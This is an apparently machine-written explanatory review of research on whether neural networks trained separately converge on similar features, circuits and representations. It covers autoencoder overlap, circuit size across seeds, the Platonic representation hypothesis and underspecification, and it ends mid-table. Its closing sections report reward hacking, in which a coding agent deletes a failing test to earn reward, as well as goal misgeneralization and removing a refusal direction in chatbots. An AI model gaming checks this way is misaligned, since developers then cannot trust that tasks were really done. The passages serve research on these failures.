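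The researchers paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the encoders and once using the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On one layer of the 160-million-weight Pythia model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

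When two autoencoders are trained on the same activity, a feature found by only one of them can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English.

These differences must come from the autoencoders, because there was only one language model. Suppose a researcher trained an autoencoder on each of two Pythia seeds and found that they shared 42% of their features after a suitable rotation. Two autoencoders trained on a single model agree no better, so this result wouldn't show that the models had learned mostly different features. Any comparison between models needs this single-model baseline.

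The baseline depends on how the autoencoder is built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with training time and decreased with the number of features. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU autoencoders with fewer features, had reported overlaps above 90%.

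The features that recur also seem to be the more useful ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them reflected low-dimensional structure that reappeared across seeds. Each autoencoder divided that structure up differently, much as two people can describe the same plane with pairs of axes at different angles.

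Shared starting weights can instead make autoencoders look too similar. Paulo and Belrose suspect this happened in a comparison of features between neighbouring layers, because its autoencoders all started from the same seed. Shared starting weights might also explain an odd result in McCann's study. Autoencoders for different Pythia seeds had feature directions that matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation. If the models differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would usually be below 0.2. Autoencoders that started from the same random directions and changed little in training could match above 0.9 regardless of what the models had learned.

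### Circuits of two, three and four units

Even if two models represent the same information, they may process it with different numbers of components. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested this first on a task with an exact answer. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Every network got all 64 possible sequences right.

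The researchers tested where a network stored the running answer by giving it two different three-digit beginnings. They copied the activity of some of its six hidden units from the second run into the first, then had the network process three more digits. If the output was what the second beginning would have led to, the copied units had carried the answer. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time.

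The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. A well-defined task and perfect accuracy therefore didn't determine how many units each network used for a single bit of information. All 30 networks could still use the same algorithm, since a network can divide one step between two units or among four.

The group then gave language models a grammatical task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary, the name that hasn't been repeated. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that the Stanford-based Mistral project had trained with a single recipe but different seeds. This time they copied the outputs of attention heads at the last token from a prompt that repeated the other name.

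The five Mistral models, which were trained from different seeds, were alike by this measure. Each needed two heads to pass the 90% threshold, and in each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. GPT-2 small, which was trained with a different recipe, needed three heads.

At a 95% threshold, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three. That difference can come from a gap as small as 94.9% versus 95.1% in how often a pair of heads works. One model went from needing two heads to needing three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. A one-head difference between two seeds may therefore be no larger than the difference between two stages of the same run.

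### One task can have several circuits

These comparisons assume that a model handles a task in one way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption by finding separate circuits for variants of the same task within the same model. A variant might have three people in the sentence instead of two, use the passive voice, or replace names with letters.

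They kept the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most for a variant and replaced the activity on the rest with activity from a contrasting prompt. They scored the circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline)/(whole model's score − baseline).

Here the score is how much higher the network rates the right answer than a wrong one, and the baseline is the score with no circuit left. A circuit that scores as well as the whole model has a faithfulness of 1.

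The researchers then tested each circuit on the other variants, in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

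Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness was larger than sampling error could explain, so some of the failures are small. A larger failure occurred in Qwen2.5, where a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 for recalling the eighth object.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain several mechanisms. The researchers searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of addition and box questions, and its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for each task separately did no better on their own task and failed on the other. A researcher who looked only at the combined circuit's faithfulness could easily have mistaken it for one general mechanism.

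This variety exists within single models, so it isn't evidence that training runs differ, but it makes runs harder to compare. If one team tests a model on two-person sentences and another tests a second model on three-person sentences, the circuits they find may differ because of the prompts. Two runs could also learn the same collection of mechanisms but apply them to different questions, and then neither "the same algorithm" nor "different algorithms" would describe them well.

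### Periodic number codes

Networks trained only on modular addition learn one closed table of sums, and they all do it with waves. A language model's training text, by contrast, contains numbers in prices, dates and page references as well as in sums. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Rai and colleagues, reported that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics instead of one algorithm. For 37 + 48, for example, one heuristic might place the answer in the eighties while another works out that it ends in 5. The second heuristic is modular arithmetic, since the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10.

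Language models have the kind of number code that such a heuristic could use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for waves that repeat at regular intervals. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model trained on ordinary text. These models included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, designs with a fixed-size state such as Mamba, and word embeddings that predate today's language models.

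The numbers in modular addition can be relabelled in ways that leave the task unchanged, so the choice of frequencies is largely left to chance. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry because people write in base ten and favour round numbers, which gives some periods an advantage. Fu and colleagues found the same waves without any model, in a count of how often each number appears in the training text.

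That count can't do arithmetic, so a shared wave is not enough to show that two models have learned the same thing. Fu and colleagues therefore asked whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained three models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
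|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. A simplified example shows how a wave can be strong even when a classifier does poorly. Suppose a model represents each number by a single value, which averages 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, with random scatter around those averages. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even almost perfectly. If the standard deviation is 5, the same cut-off is right only 54% of the time. The wave of period 2 still has about 11 times as much power as the background, because the small difference between odd and even adds up over a thousand numbers, whereas a classifier has to label each number from its single value.

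Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a classifier can search for a direction with less scatter. Fu and colleagues found that in the LSTM, variation among numbers with the same remainder obscured the periodic signal. They also proved that any linear classifier needs some periodic signal to beat chance, but that even an arbitrarily strong signal can be useless to it.

They next altered the training text to test what makes the remainders readable. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the waves remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Swapping the numbers in one passage for those in another also made the remainders much harder to read, as did limiting how many numbers could appear together. Transformers apparently learn usable number codes from the contexts in which numbers appear, not just from how common they are.

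The design and optimiser mattered too. The LSTM rose above chance when the researchers added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Changing the optimiser affected how well the classifier could read the remainders, but the waves remained. With a suitable combination of data, design and optimiser, the classifier was nearly perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in models from 124 million to 671 billion weights.

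Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition. When the numbers were too long for one token, the models had to produce the answer in blocks of three digits, each of which is a sum modulo 1,000 plus any carry. These models learned circular codes. When each number fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the code that emerged depended on the optimiser. Both versions have exact answers, but only the one with long numbers requires modular arithmetic.

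This is compatible with the idea that language models add numbers using many heuristics. Two models can store the last digit of a number in equally readable form and still combine it with other clues in different ways. The classifier shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it when it adds.

### Taking an explanation to another model

Interpretability researchers seldom check whether an explanation holds for a second model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine only one model, often at only one stage of training. One exception they mention, a study by Tigges and colleagues (2024), found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training.

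A comparison of two code-writing models suggests which parts of an explanation carry over from one model to the other. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which come from different developers and have about 7 billion weights each. For each of 58 constructs in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust, such as a "for" loop, he identified the neurons that were active whenever the construct appeared. He then excluded those that were also active when the keyword was just a word in a comment or a piece of text, and calculated the share that remained.

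The ranking of constructs by number of dedicated neurons was broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were most distinctive in layers 17 to 19 of the Qwen model and in layers 6 and 7 of the DeepSeek model. Someone studying one model could therefore reuse a list of constructs from the other, but not its layer numbers. Because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in data, design and seed, it can't show what caused the difference in layers. Much of the similarity in rankings may come from the programming languages themselves, since Wilam found that constructs with ambiguous keywords tended to have fewer dedicated neurons.

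Earlier research had suggested that a single direction in a chatbot's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested this on five models. Removing one direction in each model reduced refusals from between 65% and 91% of harmful requests to at most 1.4%. The explanation worked in all five, but the researchers had to find the direction separately for each model, by deriving candidates from its activity on harmful and harmless instructions.

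A finding about one model therefore gives researchers mostly a hypothesis about what to look for in the next. They need to search again for the relevant heads, layers and directions, and a fair test should use the same kind of prompt as the original. Checking that the mechanism exists can take relatively few interventions. To confirm that removing a single direction suppressed refusals, He and colleagues used between 120 and 200 interventions per model. They also confirmed 220 claims that some small set of heads was enough for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set was enough took many more, with between 100,000 and 300,000 needed to rule out every pair of heads in a model. Establishing that two models have circuits of exactly the same size therefore takes far more interventions than establishing that a small circuit works in both.

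## Do models trained on different data, or on images and text, converge too?

The broadest version of the convergence claim doesn't require networks to share an architecture, training data or a loss. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, trained on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. Images and text are like those shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing the world that produced them.

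A vision model and a language model take different inputs and produce different outputs, so no single function is best for both, and the proofs about losses don't imply that the two will converge. The hypothesis that they do relies instead on the premise that the same world generates both kinds of data, and on the arguments about multitask training, capacity and simplicity.

### Matching pictures with captions

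Language models can't take images as input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and recorded the activity in every layer. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs were on both lists. If a harbour and a cliff are on both lists for a lighthouse, that counts as two matches.

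Their version of the score divides the number of matches by ten instead of by the number of distinct neighbours, so two matches score 0.2. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, scored highest, but its scores fell after further training on image classification alone.

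In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that could do more of 19 visual tasks had more similar neighbours. But many of the 78 were trained on artificial images, so the weaker models may have differed from one another because of their training data as well as their ability.

The scores between image and text models were low. The highest that Huh and colleagues highlight is 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because random lists of ten from 1,023 candidates rarely overlap, so 0.16 is well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

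The result also depends on how the researchers summarised each caption and how they measured similarity. Averaging a language model's activity over all the tokens showed the trend, but using only the last token showed no strong match. CKA, which compares all pairs of inputs at once, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The researchers argued that a global measure is too strict, because it hardly matters whether two models agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are. The trend became clearer as they narrowed the comparison to closer neighbours.

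### What pictures and words leave out

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't have identical representations if their data contain different information. For example, words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which models agree only up to a limit set by their capacity and by the information their inputs share.

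They tested that version by shortening detailed image captions to various lengths. Longer captions matched the vision models better, as expected if missing information lowers the score. This also suggests that part of the match reflects how thoroughly someone has described each picture.

A smaller experiment with colours shows how two kinds of data could lead to the same representation. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, then drew a map that places colours closer together the more often they co-occur. They drew two more maps from language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three resembled a standard map of how people perceive colours. The photograph map involved no neural network, so in this case the shared structure was already in the data.

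They also acknowledge that robotics has no standard way of representing the world for models to converge on, partly because collecting data with robots is slow and expensive. They add that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and suit the available hardware, which could make models similar even if very different designs would work equally well.

Some evidence comes from outside vision and language. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven independently developed models of how atoms interact. Researchers used a shared set of reference arrangements of atoms and found that the models organised atomic environments in very similar ways despite differences in design and data. These models all describe the same physics, so this case is closer to a single well-defined task than the comparison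 of images with text is.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a vision model places pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car on a line at 0, 1 and 5, and a language model places their captions at 0, 2 and 4. With one coordinate each, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two sets of positions. Here CKA is 0.893, which looks like strong agreement.

There are only six ways to pair three captions with three pictures. Two of them score 0.893, two score 0.571 and two score 0.036, so the average is 0.5. The correct pairing scores 0.893, and so does the one that swaps the dog's and car's captions, because the swap reverses the line and reflection doesn't change CKA. A random pairing therefore has a one in three chance of scoring as well as the correct one.

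Networks are more likely to look similar by chance when they have wider layers or are compared on fewer inputs. If two networks produced unrelated random numbers, with d independent coordinates for each of n inputs, their CKA score would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 coordinates and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activity has fewer independent directions, so the effect is smaller. But larger models usually have wider layers, and can look more similar for this reason alone.

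Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this problem and a second one caused by depth. Keeping only the best score among all pairs of layers favors deeper models, because they have more pairs to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 2,304 would usually beat the highest of 144.

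### What survives the correction

Their correction estimates how high a score these two effects could produce without any real relationship:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers with the right captions, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
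4. Take as the threshold, τ, a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed.
5. Convert the real score, s, to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

A perfect match still scores 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.28 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a corrected score of 0.2, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the higher threshold.

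Gröger and colleagues applied this to the same kind of experiment, with 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| A version of CKA that already adjusts for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
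| Distance after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Ten shared neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| A hundred shared neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that global convergence largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. The increase in similarity with capability shrank, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance would explain, on both global and local measures.

The correction barely changes shared-neighbour scores, because the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, regardless of layer width. Huh and colleagues based their main result on shared neighbours, so it still holds. Gröger and colleagues say that their work refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. They propose an "Aristotelian" version, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They found the same pattern in a further test with videos and their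 descriptions, if the video model was large enough.

They also argue that models agree about which inputs are close together without agreeing on how close. Their evidence is that most pairs of models scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that counts only very near inputs. However, that test may have compared few relationships between inputs. Its uncorrected scores were all close to 1, as one would expect if the measure treated nearly every input as unrelated to every other.

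*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that comparing CKA with shared neighbours also changes two things at once, because CKA is global and uses distances, whereas shared neighbours are local and use only rankings. The study therefore measures relationships and distances separately at both scales. Gröger and colleagues do not explain why local agreement should grow when global agreement doesn't. Simon and colleagues include common representations among the phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

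### More alike before training

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all, but it can't show that the relationship comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with untrained versions of the same designs on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and only 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained models also scored higher on shared neighbours, with 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones, where chance would give less than 0.01.

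One likely explanation is that random weights transform each question without greatly changing which questions resemble each other. Two untrained networks would then both reflect the similarities already present in the text. They would easily pass a shuffle test, because shuffling the questions would destroy the match between the two networks.

The result is compatible with the claim that trained models become more alike as they improve. Networks can start out alike, diverge as they begin to learn and later become more alike again, as the predictions of the larger Pythia models did. But a high similarity score between two trained models is weak evidence that training made them alike. Similarity before training is a less plausible explanation for the match between pictures and captions, because a vision model and a language model share no raw input.

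### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang also asked whether models with similar representations reason alike. The average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models got right and 0.830 on questions that at least ten got right. Pairs of models had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

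Two other models, with 70 billion and 72 billion weights, followed the same pattern, but it reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy questions and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that science questions can have several correct methods but arithmetic has few, so models that succeed at arithmetic must work in similar ways. The contravariance principle would predict this, but they offered the explanation only after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

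To explain the other subjects, they looked at attention in six models. Attention tended to be spread more evenly over the text when questions were harder. An attention head that averages over all the text adds little of its own, which could make different models look alike. The evidence for this explanation is a moderate correlation, and they did not test whether changing the attention also changed the similarity.

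They divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but produce answers in different ways. This result is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same preprint, an average of 0.917 for deep layers.

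The CKA scores for hard and easy questions also have the baseline problem. Each group contained only about 200 questions, while the layers of these models are typically thousands of coordinates wide. With 200 questions and 4,000 independent coordinates, unrelated random activity would score about 0.95. The difference between the groups is more believable than the scores, because shared-neighbour scores were also higher for the hard questions (0.645 versus 0.584).

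A last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's activity when it answers correctly could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the directions this classifier relied on, between 3% and 7% of answers changed. A small effect is unsurprising for a signal this weak, and the test would miss information stored in a more complicated form. None of the experiments follows the models' reasoning step by step, so the title's claim that they "disagree on reasoning" goes further than the evidence. The experiments do show that high CKA is a poor guide to whether two models will give the same answer.

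### Overlapping data as a cause

Models from different developers may be similar because they were trained on the same text. GPT, Llama and PaLM all used Wikipedia and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by controlling how much two models' training sets overlapped.

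The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers, image-compressing networks and small language models. In one set of experiments, they varied the share of training examples that both models in a pair saw, from none to all. In another, they varied the tasks, for instance by changing how many categories two classifiers had in common. They repeated each comparison with ten random seeds for the image models and six for the language models.

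Networks that share more categories usually share more pictures too, so the two causes are hard to separate. The group therefore built a set of 800,000 coloured shapes and digits that every model could train on, and changed only the labels. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name shapes and the other digits. At the next level, one might learn shapes and digits while the other learned shapes and colours. At the highest, both learned all three.

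Both kinds of overlap were associated with more similar representations in nearly all the models, and the effect was strongest when the two were combined. Because the experimenters set the overlap themselves, this is better evidence that overlap causes similarity than a comparison of finished models would be. In the labelling experiment, however, the number of categories rose from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. The tasks therefore became harder as well as more alike, and difficulty alone might increase similarity.

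Overlapping data can't be the only cause of convergence, since diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces generated nearly the same images. But those sets were random samples from one collection, so they had much the same statistics, as would two random halves of the web with no pages in common.

### The defence and its critics

Phillip Isola, the senior member of the group that proposed the hypothesis, answered some of the criticism in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). He accepts that the question is far from settled and that no one paper can settle it, because researchers could compare models on any picture or sentence. He finds cases of convergence more informative than cases where it may be absent because, he says, "the endeavor of science is to find the universals".

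That is a good reason to look for agreement, but it can't show how common agreement is. Christopher Wolfram, who has studied similarity between language models, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, objects that Wikipedia's captions and pictures contain similar information by design. He argues that most of what people see has features that are hard to put into words, which is why they visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue.

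The caption experiment partly answers Efros by showing that the match weakens gradually as a caption omits more. It also supports him, because it implies that models would agree less on pictures that nobody has described carefully. The two sides may disagree more about which pictures and sentences should count than about the measurements.

### Different tasks and different seeds

When several models learn from the same data, stronger ones may resemble each other because they have all learned its quirks. Quanta's article explains why agreement between models trained on different datasets would be better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between models trained on different types of data better still. Likewise, two runs that differ only in their random seed share their data, architecture and inductive biases, and any of these could make them agree even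 if the problem had many good solutions. A vision model and a language model share much less, so a match between them has fewer other explanations.

Evidence from models trained on different kinds of data is stronger but harder to obtain. Researchers can give identical inputs to two networks trained from different random seeds, compare their outputs directly and try to pair up their neurons. With a vision model and a language model, they can compare only the representations, and that comparison requires pictures that someone has matched with text.

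The cross-modal scores also lack a realistic upper limit for comparison. A score of 1 would require two models to agree on every neighbour of every input, and even two copies of the same vision model trained from different seeds might not do that. Running the neighbour test on two such copies, with the same 1,024 Wikipedia images, would show how much a change of seed alone lowers the score. A score of 0.16 between images and captions would be much stronger evidence of convergence if the two copies scored only 0.4 than if they scored 0.9.

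## What do real-world tasks leave undetermined?

The argument for convergence needs an objective with one best function on the inputs that matter, training that gets close to that function, and internals that follow from it. Modular addition on the full table meets at least the first two conditions. Practical tasks often don't, and they fall short in four main ways:

| Situation | What goes wrong |
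|---|---|
| Some inputs never occur in training | The objective has one best function only on the inputs that do occur |
| Several cues predict the answer equally well | The best function is open wherever the cues disagree |
| Many outputs earn full marks | The objective has several best functions, even on training inputs |
| The result depends on the path of training | Runs can stop at different functions, or at the same function with different internals |

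### Inputs that training never covers

If a network were trained only on X-rays from one brand of scanner, its training loss would not depend on its outputs for images from another brand. Likewise, training loss did not constrain how the recurrent networks handled the longer sequences on which their errors varied.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue that underspecification affects most applied machine learning, and that testing models on new examples like those they were trained on doesn't reveal it. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For instance, w₁ + w₂ = 4 has infinitely many solutions, including (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2).

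One group of researchers tested for underspecification by training the same design several times, changing only details that didn't affect the ordinary test score, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, using inputs designed to check one particular property. The stress test results varied between runs in every area they tried, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) goes further, arguing that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

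D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. In one case they cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. The marks predicted the label, so ignoring them would have raised the training loss. We would therefore expect models trained from every seed to rely on them. Comparing seeds can reveal underspecification, but agreement between them doesn't show that the models are right.

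### Two cues that always agree

A model with two weights is enough to show how the seed can settle a question that the data leave open. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1, and two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label in every training example. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive. Its cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^(−y · score)).

In training, y times the score is always w₁ + w₂, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Now give the model an input on which the features disagree, with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. The score becomes w₁ − w₂, which training never measured:

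| Weights | Training loss | Score when the features disagree | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | +4 | 16 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | −4 | 16 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0 | 8 |

Gradient descent without weight decay can't resolve this. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so every step adds the same amount to each, and the difference between them stays at the initial value set by the random seed. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) passes through (2.2, 1.8) and gives +1 a probability of 60% on the new input. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.1) passes through (1.85, 2.15) and gives it 43%. Both probabilities are near 50% because the starting weights are so small, but they favor opposite labels, and more training won't change either one.

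Weight decay shrinks the difference between the two weights at every step, so it favours (2, 2), which has the smallest weights of any pair that adds up to 4. All seeds now give a score of 0, which is equivalent to a coin toss. If only the first feature actually determines the label, (4, 0) was the right solution, and weight decay has moved every run away from it.

The problem is worse if the two features are in different units. Suppose the second feature takes the values +2 and −2 instead. The smallest weights that give the same training scores are (0.8, 1.6), and when the features disagree the score is 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4. Every run now follows the second feature only because it was recorded on a larger scale.

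McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a real case of competing cues. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

On ordinary test sentences, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies relied on grammar or just checked if the second sentence reused the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

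The new sentences fell into six broad categories, and the copies performed reasonably consistently on five of them. Nearly all the disagreement was in the sixth, which contained sentences where the word-overlap cue gives the wrong answer.

The weights of the BERT copies differed in a way that the two-weight model doesn't capture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies lie in separate valleys of the loss, one for those that had learned some grammar and another for those that relied on word overlap. Extra training on the same sentences would be unlikely to move a copy between them. In the two-weight model, no barrier separates (4, 0) from (0, 4), because the solutions lie along a straight line with the same loss everywhere.

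The same ambiguity can affect what a system tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions instead of from examples of the right ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin. In training, going for the coin nearly always meant going to the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines such cases, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

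In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents played capably on levels where the intended goal and a substitute coincided. On levels where the two differed, some agents still pursued the substitute skilfully, although training had rewarded only the intended goal. Language models can also learn a substitute. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every training question was A, and the model learned to favour that position over the content of the options.

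The outcome in these examples need not vary with the seed. If "choose A" is much easier to learn than the subject matter, every run may converge on that unwanted solution, just as every run followed the larger feature above.

### Several answers with full marks

Having many acceptable outputs doesn't defeat the argument by itself, since predicting text still has a single best set of probabilities. Ties appear when training gives every acceptable output the same reward. As Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, point out, a coding agent can pass its tests by repairing the program or by deleting the test that exposes the fault. If the grader awards 1 point either way, the expected reward is

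p(repair) + p(delete).

An agent scores 1 whether it always repairs the program, always deletes the test, or alternates between the two. So the objective has no single best function, even on the training problems.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from it. This makes the best policy unique. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of output y and r(y) is the reward, the best probability is proportional to

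p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model repairs the program in 3% of attempts, deletes the test in 1%, and fails in the rest. With β = 0.2, the best policy repairs in about 65% of attempts, deletes in 22%, and fails in 14%. The ratio of repairs to deletions stays at three to one because both earn the same reward. As with weight decay, the target is unique for a given starting model, but it isn't what the developer wanted. Two runs generally share a target only if they begin from the same starting model.

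In real runs, the model also has to find the rewarded outputs by trial and error. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this across 325 reinforcement-learning runs, in which Qwen3 models of two sizes solved programming problems with loopholes. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. For each run, they recorded the onset, the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

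The onset of hacking varied considerably between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. A higher rate of hacking before training didn't always mean an earlier onset.

Chance has more influence here than in ordinary training because the model learns from its own attempts. The runs averaged about 256 attempts per step. If a model tries a trick once in 1,000 attempts, the trick appears in the first step in only about 23% of runs. Once the trick earns a reward, the model uses it more often and has more chances to earn the reward again. The order of the problems also affected which rewarded behaviour took over. Presenting them from easy to hard, which many developers would regard as harmless, made hacking worse.

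A change of objective can remove some of this freedom. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Both use the margin, m, which measures how much further the model has come to favour the better answer than it did at the start. The losses for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are

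DPO: −log σ(βm), and IPO: (m − 1/(2τ))²,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β and τ are constants. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. The IPO loss has its minimum at 1/(2τ), which was 5 in this experiment. After 1,000 steps, four seeds had these margins:

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
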